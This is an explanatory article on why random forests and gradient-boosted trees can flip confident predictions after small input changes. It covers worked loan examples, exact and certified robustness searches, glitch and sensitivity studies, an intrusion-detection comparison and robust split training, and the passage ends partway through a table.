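# Why tree ensembles make confident wrong predictions after small input changes, and whether context-aware models could abstain

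## How a tree ensemble turns an input into a prediction

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that adds or averages the outputs of many decision trees. Each decision tree puts an input through a short series of yes-or-no tests and ends at a stored number. The two common kinds are random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Both are used mainly on tables, where each row is a case, such as a loan applicant, patient or network connection, and each column is a feature.

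*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes tables of this sort as the most frequently used form of data, with applications in medical diagnosis, creditworthiness and fraud detection. *Beyond Churn* (2026), a project on retail banking, uses XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting program, because it copes with balances, counts and ratios that interact, accepts missing values and trains quickly on ordinary processors. But *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 16 models on 51 real tables, found that newer neural networks do about as well as gradient-boosted trees or better, as do pretrained networks on small tables.

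A small change to one column can reverse a tree ensemble's prediction, and the model sometimes assigns a high probability to the wrong answer. This can happen because of how the trees compute their output.

### Tests, leaves and sums

Write an input as a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, one per feature. Each inner node of a tree holds one test of the form

$$x_j \le t,$$

where $j$ picks out a feature and $t$ is the threshold, a fixed number that training has chosen. If the test holds, the input goes to the left, otherwise to the right. After a few tests it arrives at a leaf, an end node that stores a constant. In a single classification tree, according to scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the documentation of a widely used software library, that constant is the fraction of training rows of each class that ended up in the leaf. A leaf that caught 18 borrowers who repaid and 2 who defaulted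 gives every later arrival a 0.9 probability of repayment.

*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) proposed growing many such trees with some randomness in each. Each tree is trained on rows drawn with replacement from the original data, which leaves out about a third of the original rows. At each node, the algorithm searches only a small random group of features for a split. The trees' predictions are combined by vote or, in many implementations, by averaging their class fractions. Combining trees can greatly reduce error. On a letter-recognition data set, the individual trees in Breiman's forest misclassified 19.8% of cases and the whole forest 3.5%.

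Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence. The procedure that Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, set out starts from a constant guess. It works out, for every training row, which way the current prediction should move to lower the error, fits a small tree to those corrections and adds the tree to the sum. Then it repeats. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, write the finished model as

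$$F(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x),$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the value of the leaf that $x$ reaches in tree $k$. They also shrink each new tree by a constant factor, which leaves later trees something to correct.

With two classes, $F(x)$ is a score that can be any number, positive or negative. The logistic function converts it into a probability:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-F(x)}}.$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of one half. (Friedman's formula has $2F$ in place of $F$ because his score is half the log-odds.) Confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the class it predicts, not a measure of how far that probability should be trusted.

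### Three trees and a loan

A hypothetical lender's model uses two features, yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of dollars. The model has three trees, each two tests deep, and predicts repayment if the sum of their outputs is positive.

| Tree | First test | If the first test holds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | income ≤ 50 | debt ≤ 10: +0.2, otherwise −1.0 | debt ≤ 30: +1.0, otherwise −0.4 |
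| 2 | debt ≤ 20 | income ≤ 49.5: −0.8, otherwise +0.9 | income ≤ 80: −1.1, otherwise +0.3 |
| 3 | income ≤ 49.8 | debt ≤ 12: +0.1, otherwise −0.9 | debt ≤ 25: +0.7, otherwise −0.6 |

An applicant earns 50.4 and owes 18. In tree 1, the applicant reaches a leaf with value +1.0 because the income is above 50 and the debt is at most 30. Trees 2 and 3 contribute +0.9 and +0.7. These values add up to a score of 2.6, which the logistic function converts to a repayment probability of 0.93.

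Now lower the income to 49.4 and leave the debt alone. All three trees send the applicant to a different leaf:

| Income, with debt at 18 | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Score | Probability of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 50 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +0.7 | 2.6 | 0.93 |
| above 49.8, up to 50 | −1.0 | +0.9 | +0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| above 49.5, up to 49.8 | −1.0 | +0.9 | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| 49.5 or less | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −2.7 | 0.06 |

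A 1,000-dollar drop in income, about 2%, has changed the prediction from 93% confidence in repayment to 94% confidence in default. The example is contrived, with three of its four income thresholds within 500 dollars of one another. Whether training on real data produces such clusters is an empirical question.

In general, each leaf corresponds to a box in the space of inputs, because each test on the path to it limits one feature from above or below. Tree 1's +1.0 leaf, for instance, is the box of all applicants with income above 50 and debt of at most 30. An input reaches one leaf in each tree, and these leaves, called its leaf combination, determine the output. The inputs that share a leaf combination are those in the overlap of its leaves' boxes, which is also a box. Three trees with four leaves each could in principle give 64 combinations, but only 18 can occur here, because no income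 is both above 50 and at most 49.5.

The score is constant within each of these regions. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) therefore describes tree ensembles as non-continuous step functions: the slope is zero within a region and does not exist at its edge, where the output jumps. The usual attacks on neural networks follow the slope of the output towards a wrong answer, so they can't be used directly on tree ensembles. Constant regions also mean that very different inputs can get the same score. With a debt of 18, incomes of 51 thousand and 51 million both score exactly 0.93, because no relevant income threshold lies between them.

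### How small is a small change

To say that a model is fragile, one needs a limit on how far the input may move. The perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, is that limit. Work on tree ensembles often applies it to each feature separately, which amounts to measuring the distance between an input $x$ and its changed copy $x'$ by the largest single change:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_j |x'_j - x_j| \le \varepsilon.$$

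The symbol on the left is the L-infinity norm. Every feature may change by up to $\varepsilon$ at once, so the permitted inputs form a box around $x$. Using a single $\varepsilon$ only makes sense if the features share a scale. In the loan example, both features are in thousands of dollars. When features have different scales, researchers commonly rescale each one first.

Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, give the standard definition of an adversarial example. Let $f(x)$ be the predicted class and $y$ the correct one. Then $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ when

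$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \qquad f(x) = y, \qquad f(x') \ne f(x).$$

(They use a strict inequality for the distance, which makes no practical difference.) If the applicant earning 50.4 repays, the copy with an income of 49.4 is an adversarial example at a budget of 1. The definition assumes that the right answer for $x'$ is still $y$, without making this a condition. That assumption is easy to accept when income changes by 1,000 dollars, but much harder when it changes by 30,000.

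Instead of fixing a budget, one can ask how far the nearest reversal is. Zhang and colleagues define the smallest adversarial change as

$$r^*(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + \delta) \ne f(x),$$

where $\delta$ is the list of changes to the features. They treat other ways of measuring distance too, such as the sum of the changes. For a correctly classified input, an adversarial example exists exactly when the budget is at least $r^*$. For the applicant at 50.4 the answer is 0.6: an income of 49.8 brings the score to −1.0, and no debt threshold is close enough to matter.

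A second applicant, who earns 60 and also owes 18, reaches the same three leaves and gets the same 0.93. This applicant's prediction stays the same if income and debt each change by up to 7,000 dollars, and it flips only once the debt passes 25. The probability does not reflect this difference between the applicants because it is constant across the region, while the distance to the region's edge varies.

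The smallest adversarial change is also a worst case, and random errors of the same size may not flip the prediction. Suppose the first applicant's recorded income is off by a random amount, with every error between −1 and +1 equally likely. The prediction then flips one time in five, while an attacker who chooses the error from the same range can flip it every time.

### Unstable trees in the older sense

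Long before anyone attacked decision trees with adversarial examples, statisticians called them unstable because of their sensitivity to the training data. According to the scikit-learn documentation, small variations in that data can produce a completely different tree, and combining trees in an ensemble reduces the problem. An adversarial example instead changes the input to a model that has already been trained.

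The older kind of instability has a precise definition and, for averaged models, something close to a cure. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, compare a model $\hat f$ trained on all $n$ rows with the model $\hat f^{\setminus i}$ trained without row $i$. They count a training method as stable if, for every data set and every input $x$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left\{ |\hat f(x) - \hat f^{\setminus i}(x)| > \gamma \right\} \le \beta.$$

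This means that at most a share $\beta$ of the possible deletions change the prediction by more than $\gamma$. They prove that bagging, which trains many copies of a model on random samples of the rows and averages their predictions, makes any method with bounded output stable in this sense. Their bound limits the average change from removing one row to about 0.02 when outputs lie between 0 and 1, there are 500 training rows, and a very large number of copies are each trained on a random half of them. In a simulation with 500 rows and 40 features, a single regression tree up to 50 tests deep was highly unstable, while the average of 10,000 such trees stayed within the bound.

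The theorem holds even when an adversary picks $x$, but it does not protect against adversarial examples. A training method that ignores its data and always returns the three loan trees above is perfectly stable, because dropping a training row changes nothing. A 600-dollar change can still reverse the prediction for the applicant at 50.4.

Ma and Sun (2026), in *Feature Bagging Provides Stability*, measure how much a prediction changes when a column is removed and the model is retrained without it. They prove that selecting features at random, as a random forest does, can reduce this change. They also suggest that methods that are stable in this way are more robust to corrupted feature values. But the same distinction applies here, because their guarantees concern retraining without the column, while a corrupted value reaches a model already trained with that column.

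Averaging can break one large step into many small ones. In a forest of 500 trees that average their probabilities, one tree can shift the result by at most 1/500, and trees grown on different samples tend to place their thresholds at slightly different values. How much this helps depends on how many of the steps fall within the budget and whether they push in the same direction, as all three do in the loan example. Boosted trees have no such limit on each tree's effect, because their leaf values are added without dividing by the number of trees.

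### Three claims about the cause and the cure

A tempting diagnosis of this fragility joins three claims, and each of them could be true or false without the others.

Splitting on thresholds makes sudden jumps in a tree ensemble's prediction possible, but that doesn't establish that thresholds cause the fragility. Real inputs may not lie close to harmful thresholds, and models without thresholds may not do better on the same tabular data. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) evaluated detectors for network attacks. Its random forest and XGBoost model still caught 99.8% and 99.3% of attack records after an attacker had altered them under a budget of 0.5, and an exact search for evasions confirmed that the models were robust within the permitted changes.

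A path through a tree combines features, so the second claim, that trees lack context, is wrong if taken literally. In tree 1 above, a debt of 18 contributes +1.0 or −1.0 depending on income. The claim is more defensible if it means that no node compares two features with each other and nothing in the model checks whether a row makes sense as a whole, for instance whether a stated monthly income is a twelfth of the yearly one.

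The third claim is that a context-aware model would either keep the right answer after a small change to the input or abstain, meaning it would decline to predict and pass the case to a person or another system. Such a model might interpret a value using the other features, labelled examples supplied with the input, or the meanings of the column names. A model that abstained on every applicant would never make a confident mistake, so a test of this claim must measure both how often the model abstains on altered inputs and how often it still answers ordinary ones.

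## How small a change is enough to flip a prediction

A change of 0.6 is enough to flip the prediction for the applicant who earns 50.4 and owes 18. With three trees, anyone can find that number by trying the nearby thresholds. A real ensemble may have hundreds of trees, and crossing one threshold can undo the effect of crossing another, so trying them one at a time may miss the smallest change. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) shows how to find it exactly by turning the search into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which every condition is linear and some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers exist for such programs.

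### The exact search

The score depends on an input only through the answers to the trees' tests, so the program works with those answers instead of the feature values. Each distinct test gets a variable that is 1 if the altered input passes it and 0 if it fails. The loan model has four tests on income and five on debt. Write $p_{50}$ for the test "income ≤ 50", $q_{10}$ for "debt ≤ 10", and so on. A chain of inequalities for each feature rules out contradictory answers, such as yes to "income ≤ 49.5" and no to "income ≤ 50":

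$$p_{49.5} \le p_{49.8} \le p_{50} \le p_{80}, \qquad q_{10} \le q_{12} \le q_{20} \le q_{25} \le q_{30}.$$

Each leaf also gets a variable, which is 1 if the altered input ends there and 0 otherwise. Let $l_1$ to $l_4$ stand for tree 1's leaves, with values +0.2, −1.0, +1.0 and −0.4. These constraints tie them to the tests:

$$
\begin{aligned}
l_1 + l_2 &= p_{50} = 1 - (l_3 + l_4),\\
l_1 &\le q_{10} \le 1 - l_2,\\
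l_3 &\le q_{30} \le 1 - l_4.
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line puts the active leaf on the left side of the tree exactly when income is at most 50. The other two lines constrain the lower tests only when the input reaches them. An input that ends in the +0.2 leaf must have a debt of at most 10, and one that ends in the −1.0 leaf must have a debt above 10. If the input goes down the other side of the tree, $q_{10}$ may be 0 or 1. Trees 2 and 3 have constraints of the same form.

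To reverse a prediction of repayment, the values $v_i$ of the active leaves must add up to zero or less:

$$\sum_i v_i\, l_i \le 0,$$

where the sum runs over all twelve leaves. What remains is the distance. The applicant's income has to fall by 0.4 to reach 50, by 0.6 to reach 49.8 and by 0.9 to reach 49.5. A weighted sum of the test variables reproduces these amounts:

$$0.4\,p_{50} + 0.2\,p_{49.8} + 0.3\,p_{49.5} + 29.6\,(1 - p_{80}).$$

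The last term is the rise needed to get above 80. Debt has a similar expression. The program adds a variable, $b$, and minimises it. $b$ must be at least as large as both expressions. For this applicant, the solution has $p_{50}$ and $p_{49.8}$ at 1, $p_{49.5}$ at 0 and $b = 0.6$. With a different objective, the same program finds the fewest features that must change, or the smallest sum of changes.

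Extra constraints can limit the search to inputs that make sense. Tables often store a category such as occupation as several 0-or-1 columns, exactly one of which is 1. Kantchelian and colleagues enforce this with a single equation. Without it, the smallest change that flips the prediction might mark someone as both a nurse and a farmer.

### Why the search is hard, and some ways around it

Deciding whether a tree ensemble gives any input a positive score is NP-complete, even with no limit on how far that input is from the original. Kantchelian and colleagues prove this by converting 3-SAT into a tree ensemble. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "A or not B or C".

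Each variable in the 3-SAT formula becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 counts as true. Each clause becomes a tree with one leaf for the case in which the clause is false. That leaf holds $-m$, where $m$ is the number of clauses, and every other leaf holds +1. If all clauses are true, the score is $m$. If any clause is false, its tree contributes $-m$ and the others contribute at most $m - 1$, so the score is at most −1. A polynomial-time method that could always determine whether a positive score is possible would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP.

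To find the smallest change that flips a single tree's prediction, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, measure the distance from the input to each leaf's box (the region of inputs that reach that leaf) and take the nearest leaf with a different prediction. This takes time proportional to the size of the tree. In an ensemble, an input reaches one leaf in every tree, so the boxes of those leaves must share a region. To find such combinations, they draw a graph in which each leaf is a point and join two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. If every pair in a group of boxes overlaps, the whole group has a region in common, so some input can reach any set of leaves, one per tree, that are all joined to each other. When the number of features is small and fixed, a program can list all of these sets in polynomial time.

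For larger models, Chen and colleagues compute a guarantee that may be too cautious. It adds up the worst leaf in each tree that is reachable within the budget, treating each tree separately. At a budget of 0.5, the worst leaves within reach of the loan applicant hold −1.0, +0.9 and +0.7. Their sum is still positive, at +0.6, so the prediction of repayment is certified. The bound is loose when one tree's worst leaf needs an income above 50 and another's needs one below 49.5, because no single input can reach both. Chen and colleagues tighten it by merging the trees in small groups and keeping only the combinations of leaves that a single input can reach. They can then merge the groups again, or stop at any stage with a valid bound.

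An attack gives an upper bound on the smallest change that flips a prediction, because the smallest change can be no larger than one that works. Kantchelian and colleagues also built a fast attack that repeatedly changes whichever single feature moves the score most, until the prediction flips. Black-box attacks work without access to the trees, using only the labels or scores the model returns for altered inputs.

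### Distances on real data

Early results suggested that tree ensembles' predictions were easy to flip. Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven models to tell handwritten 2s from 6s in greyscale images of 784 pixels, and took 100 test images that all seven classified correctly. The boosted trees and the random forest had error rates of 0.25% and 0.20%, similar to those of a neural network and a support vector machine, but their predictions were the easiest to flip under all four distance measures in the study.

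The comparison favors the neural network and the support vector machine, because the researchers could only attack those two heuristically, and a better attack might have found smaller changes. But they also computed exact distances for two linear models and a piecewise linear one, and the predictions of all three were harder to flip than those of the trees. A bigger reservation is that images are unusual as tabular data, because they have hundreds of features on the same scale, and each can change separately.

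Chen and colleagues later measured ordinary boosted trees on nine data sets, with each feature scaled to run from 0 to 1. The averages for seven of them, for changes to all features at once, were:

| Data set | Certified lower bound | Exact smallest change | Black-box attack's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.221 |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.152 |
| Diabetes | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.064 |
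| ijcnn1 (a benchmark with 22 features) | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.047 |
| Forest cover | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.058 |
| Higgs (particle physics) | 0.0022 | 0.0028 | 0.015 |
| Web spam | 0.0005 | 0.00076 | 0.027 |

(The exact averages for forest cover and Higgs rest on 50 inputs each, the others on 500.)

For the same kind of model, the change needed to flip a prediction is a fifth of each feature's range on one data set and less than a thousandth on another. Some of this difference may come from measuring changes relative to the range. If one row in a table has an income of ten million dollars, a thousandth of the range is about 10,000 dollars, which is a large change in income for most people.

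For the web spam model, the black-box attack overestimated the smallest change that flips a prediction by a factor of about 35, which would make the model seem much more robust than it is. The exact search is slow, taking 68 minutes per input on the Higgs model, compared with 1.3 seconds for the lower bound.

### When a flip is an error

These distances don't show whether the flipped prediction is wrong. A university that admits everyone above a certain grade will accept one applicant and reject another who is nearly identical, and a perfect model of its decisions would do the same. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, then try to distinguish flips that the data gives reason to expect from flips that it doesn't.

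Chandra and colleagues checked a robustly trained 60-tree model for the ijcnn1 data at 2,200 random test points. Using a verification tool, they found that for 258 of these points, an input change of at most 0.004 could flip the prediction. They then looked at the training rows within the same distance of each of the 258 points. They called the flip anticipated if two of those rows had different labels (35 points), unanticipated if there were at least two rows and all had the same label (137), and inconclusive if there were fewer than two rows (86).

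About half of the flips contradicted the nearby evidence, and another third happened where there was hardly any evidence nearby. The method assumes the training labels are correct, so one mislabelled row can turn an error into an anticipated flip. The proportions also vary a great deal between models. In six of the nine other models that Chandra and colleagues tested, most flips were anticipated. One of the six was a breast-cancer model with a budget of 0.278, and mixed labels are to be expected in a neighbourhood that wide.

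Chandra and colleagues propose a stricter sign of trouble, which they call a glitch. Take three inputs $x^-$, $x$ and $x^+$ that differ only in feature $i$. For a model that outputs one of two classes, they form a glitch if

$$x^-_i < x_i < x^+_i, \qquad \|x^+ - x^-\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad f(x^-) = f(x^+) \ne f(x).$$

In a glitch, the prediction changes and then changes back within a narrow range of inputs, as if a university rejected grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepted 8.65. For a model with a numerical output, the output at the middle point must be lower than at both outer points or higher than at both. The size of the glitch is the smaller of the two jumps in output divided by the distance between the outer points. The search found 34 glitches around the same 2,200 points.

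The loan model has no glitches, because at every level of debt its score rises or stays level as income goes up. The score falls too far when income drops by 1,000 dollars, but a lender would accept the direction of the change. A search for glitches would therefore miss the applicant at 50.4, although a flip can be a serious error without being a glitch. A glitch can also be correct, because some real quantities are harmful both above and below a safe range, though that range is rarely this narrow.

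The most striking case comes from an XGBoost model that Chandra and colleagues trained to judge whether a breast mass is malignant. One feature is the mean number of concave points in the outlines of the cells, and higher values usually point towards cancer. With everything else fixed, the model gave these outputs:

| Mean concave points | Predicted probability of malignancy |
|---|---|
| 0.05069 | 0.80 |
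| 0.05259 | 0.29 |
| 0.05390 | 0.71 |

Three oncologists confirmed that this is an anomaly. However, the record also lists the standard error of the cell radius as −0.6, and a standard error can't be negative, so no patient could have this record. The model does behave this way on the record, but the example doesn't show that it would do so for a real patient.

### Searching the whole input space

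Any solver that can choose every feature value may produce impossible records. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem while studying a related question in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*. They call a model sensitive to a feature if there are two inputs that differ only in that feature and get opposite predictions, and they can require both predictions to be confident. The feature may change by any amount.

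On Adult, a census table often used to predict income, a plain search found a person whose prediction depended on whether they were 66 or 86 years old. This person had never worked, yet had an occupation in transport and worked 92 hours a week. Varshney and colleagues therefore changed the search in two ways. For each feature, they calculated the share of training rows in each interval between thresholds, and they favoured inputs with a high product of these shares. They also excluded boxes that contain no training rows. Together, the changes cut the average distance from the data to the nearest such case from 0.57 to 0.17.

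The new search also found a pair for age in the Adult dataset. Both records describe a self-employed manager who works 40 hours a week, aged 33 in one and 46 in the other. This pair is far more believable, except that the person is listed as both female and a husband. Multiplying the shares treats the features as independent, so two common values raise the product even if they hardly ever occur together.

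It is computationally hard to determine whether changing a given feature can flip an ensemble's prediction, even when each tree has only one test. Varshney and colleagues prove this using the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some integers in a list add up to exactly $k$. Each integer gets a tree that contributes either 0 or that integer. Another tree tests the feature being changed and contributes $-k - 0.5$ or $-k + 0.5$. Changing that feature can reverse the sign of the total only if the integers contributed by the other trees sum to $k$. Their program still handled ensembles of up to 800 trees, and it answered all 1,290 single-feature questions about two-class models within an hour each.

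One pair of inputs shows that a weak spot exists, but not how common weak spots are. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) counts them. The thresholds divide the input space into regions, and a region is sensitive if crossing a few thresholds of the chosen feature can change the score by more than a set amount. The loan model has five income bands and six debt bands, so it has 30 regions. In 15 of them, crossing a single income threshold changes the score by more than 1.5.

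Naik and colleagues estimate the number of sensitive regions to within a chosen error, at a chosen level of confidence. Their tool finished 1,552 of 3,194 test cases within half an hour each, while the next best method finished 721. On the Adult data, penalizing extra splits more heavily during training tended to reduce the number of sensitive regions with hardly any loss of accuracy.

The number of sensitive regions doesn't measure how big they are or how many people fall into them. In the loan model, 8 of the 15 sensitive regions lie in income bands only 200 or 300 dollars wide.

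### Tree ensembles that held firm

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* provides the strongest evidence against the idea that tree ensembles are inherently fragile. It compared four network-attack detectors: a random forest of 100 trees, an XGBoost model of 300 trees, a convolutional neural network, and an FT-Transformer, which applies the attention mechanism of language models to the columns of a table. The data came from a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection of recorded network traffic. Without duplicates, it contains 1.7 million flows, which are summaries of single connections, described by 82 numerical features. The study set each detector's alarm threshold to flag about 1% of harmless flows and repeated the whole experiment with five random samples of the data.

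An attacker could alter 42 of the 82 features. These describe what the attacking machine sends and when, and quantities that depend on that traffic, such as flow duration and bytes per second. The other 40, including the victim's replies, the protocol and its control flags, stayed fixed. The study measured the budget for these changes in standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. With a budget of 0.2, the attacker can nearly double a typical feature, and with 0.5, they can multiply it by five.

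The black-box attack went through the modifiable features in random order, tried the largest permitted step up and down, and kept any change that lowered the score. Fixed-size steps can skip a narrow band between two thresholds, so another search for the tree ensembles tried values just below and above the thresholds within reach. For each model, the table gives the lowest share of attack flows detected under any of the study's attacks, and the average detection of attack families absent from its training data.

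| Model | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.5 | Unseen attack families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 99.3% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 99.2% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6% | 66.7% | 22.8% |

The study then ran Kantchelian and colleagues' exact program on up to 200 flows per attack family in each of the five samples. At a budget of 0.2, certified detection was at least 99.8% for the random forest and 100.0% for XGBoost. At 0.5, it was at least 98.8% and 99.3%, respectively. (Oddly, XGBoost's certified 100.0% is higher than the 99.7% from the heuristic search, and the paper doesn't explain why.) The neural networks had no exact test, so their true detection rates could be even lower than those measured. Random changes of the same size hardly affected the networks, but they failed against changes chosen to cause errors, even though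 they have no thresholds on single features.

The neural networks' failures and the trees' resistance to the attacks didn't depend on inconsistent inputs. The study checked eight identities among the features, for example that bytes per second equal total bytes divided by duration. All of them held in every unaltered test flow. After an attack, an identity that involved an altered feature failed in 74% to 93% of flows, depending on the attack and the budget. The study then repeated the main attacks and recomputed the dependent features after every step. At a budget of 0.5, the black-box attack left detection at 99.7% for the forest, 99.4% for XGBoost, 20.7% for the convolutional network and 65.6% for the FT-Transformer, all within about two percentage points of the earlier results.

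The tree ensembles also kept their advantage when the models were trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic. On a second data set, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the forest still detected 99.8% of altered attacks at budgets up to 0.2 and XGBoost detected 99.1%, compared with 96.3% for the convolutional network.

Robustness to small changes in known attacks did not help much with detecting new ones. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* removed one family of attacks at a time from the training data, then tested the models on that family. XGBoost detected only 10% of port scans and 4% of password-guessing attacks when it had not trained on them. The forest did better on average, but its results were erratic. It caught more than 80% of unseen port scans with two of the five random samples and about a quarter with the other three. An ensemble can therefore be certified within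 a budget around familiar inputs and still classify an unfamiliar attack as harmless.

A simple form of rejection didn't solve this. The study retrained both tree ensembles to name the attack family, and raised an alarm when a model predicted an attack family or predicted "harmless" with too little confidence. With false alarms still held at 1%, average detection of unseen families rose from 40.2% to 52.7% for XGBoost but fell from 76.2% to 67.0% for the forest. Both models still missed more than 70% of unseen port scans. Detectors trained only on harmless traffic did worse, at 10.5% and 4.6%. They scored many unseen attacks as less unusual than the most unusual 1% of harmless flows.

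### Which features can move

The study suggests that the trees may have resisted the attack because many of their splits use the 40 features the attacker can't change, but it didn't test this. One could test it by rerunning the exact program with all 82 features free to change. Freezing a feature can only remove ways to flip a prediction, so the smallest adversarial change over all 82 features can't be larger than the smallest over the 42 the attacker can change, and it might be much smaller.

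The test also covered only whether an attack could pass as harmless, not whether a small change could make harmless traffic set off an alarm. Models this accurate probably give nearly all harmless flows very low scores, which would put the alarm threshold well below a probability of one half. An attack's score would then have to fall further to avoid an alarm than to reverse an ordinary prediction, which flips at one half.

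Chen and colleagues' method can set a separate limit on how much each feature may change, because the permitted inputs still form a box. They applied such limits to images of handwritten digits, letting one pixel change at a time. In a given image, many pixels could take any value from black to white without changing the prediction, but a small change to one of a few others could flip it. Using the same limit for every feature would not show these differences.

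The right limits also depend on what causes the change. An attacker who controls one end of a connection can't rewrite the other end's replies, so holding those 40 features fixed is reasonable for intrusion detection. A faulty sensor or a typing error can change any column, including the ones the trees rely on most. The certified 99.8% and 100.0% don't cover such errors. The web-spam model that flips at changes of less than a thousandth of each feature's range may be safe from an attacker who can alter only a few features.

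## Why training puts thresholds where small changes can cross them

A threshold only does harm if inputs lie close enough to cross it, and distances measured on real data show that many do. One explanation is how training chooses splits. At each node, the algorithm tries many features and thresholds and keeps the pair with the best score on the training rows. The score depends only on which rows go left and which go right, so a row that barely clears the threshold counts the same as one far away. The score therefore doesn't penalize a threshold for having many rows close to it.

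This describes the standard algorithms accurately, but it shows only that thresholds may end up close to many rows. To blame training, we also need evidence that another split would have been nearly as accurate and harder to cross.

### What the score leaves out

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, start from the score that XGBoost uses. For each training row $i$, let $g_i$ be the slope of the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) at the model's current prediction, and let $h_i$ be its curvature. A split that sends the rows $L$ to the left and $R$ to the right gets the score

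$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\left(\sum_{i\in L} g_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i\in L} h_i + \lambda} + \frac{\left(\sum_{i\in R} g_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i\in R} h_i + \lambda} - \frac{\left(\sum_{i} g_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i} h_i + \lambda}\right] - \gamma.$$

The constant $\lambda$ penalizes extreme leaf values, and $\gamma$ penalizes extra leaves. The score is high when the slopes within each side mostly have the same sign, because a single leaf value can then correct most of the errors on that side. The formula doesn't include the feature values themselves.

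Take ten borrowers. Five defaulted, with incomes of 30, 35, 40, 49.5 and 49.8 thousand dollars. Five repaid, with incomes of 50.2, 50.5, 60, 70 and 80. Four of those who repaid owe at most 10 thousand, and the other six borrowers owe at least 30. If the model starts by giving everyone a repayment probability of one half, the logistic loss gives each defaulter $g = 0.5$, each repayer $g = -0.5$, and everyone $h = 0.25$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, two candidate splits score as follows:

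$$\text{income} \le 50:\ \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{2.5^2}{2.25} + \tfrac{2.5^2}{2.25}\right) = 2.78, \qquad \text{debt} \le 20:\ \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{2^2}{2} + \tfrac{2^2}{2.5}\right) = 1.80.$$

Training picks the income split because it separates the two groups perfectly, while the debt split puts one borrower on the wrong side. But four of the ten borrowers are within 500 dollars of the income threshold, and nobody is closer than 10,000 dollars to the debt threshold. The income split would still score 2.78 if the defaulters all earned less than 20,000 dollars and the repayers all earned more than 80,000.

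The threshold of 50 is halfway between 49.8 and 50.2, so it is as far from both borrowers as possible. But the algorithm doesn't compare the width of that gap with the gap in debt.

### Giving up some accuracy for distance

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten points that have two features. The best ordinary split classifies eight of them correctly, but all ten lie within the perturbation budget of the threshold. An attacker can push the eight correct points across it and leave the two misclassified points in place, which reduces accuracy from 80% to 0%. A threshold on the other feature keeps 70% accuracy under any attack within the same budget, because seven points are on the correct side and too far away to cross.

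*The Search for Optimal Robust Classification Trees* (Demirören, 2025) gives a more realistic example. An insurer uses a decision tree that approves coverage for a car crash if the driver's blood alcohol level was at most 0.05, the legal limit. Many crashes involve drivers just above the limit, so a slightly falsified reading would get them covered. With a threshold of 0.03, a driver at 0.051 would have to lower the reading by at least 0.021 instead of 0.001.

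The lower threshold guards against forged readings, but it also turns down honest claims from drivers between 0.03 and 0.05. A driver at 0.04, for example, was within the law and now has no cover. This drawback is small only if few drivers fall in that range. Both examples are constructed, so they show that a safer split can exist, but not how often one exists in real data.

### Training for the worst case

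To make the algorithm prefer such splits, Chen and colleagues replace the ordinary score with the lowest score an attacker could cause. Let $S(j, \eta, I)$ be the ordinary score of splitting the rows $I$ on feature $j$ at threshold $\eta$. The robust score is

$$RS(j, \eta, I) = \min_{I'} S(j, \eta, I'),$$

where $I'$ runs over all the data sets that result from moving each row by at most $\varepsilon$ per feature. Training then picks the feature and threshold with the highest robust score, which makes it a max-min problem.

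To find the minimum, the algorithm only has to consider moving the rows that can switch sides. Changes to other features don't affect a split on feature $j$, so a row can switch only if its value of that feature lies between $\eta - \varepsilon$ and $\eta + \varepsilon$. Chen and colleagues call these rows the ambiguity set. Each can go left or right, so 40 such rows allow about a trillion arrangements, and the algorithm would have to search them again for every candidate split. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues therefore check only four arrangements and take the lowest score.

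With a budget of 1,000 dollars, the ambiguity set of the income split contains the borrowers who earn 49.5, 49.8, 50.2 and 50.5:

| What the four borrowers near the threshold do | Left side of the income split | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stay where they are | 5 defaulters | 2.78 |
| All go right | 3 defaulters | 1.05 |
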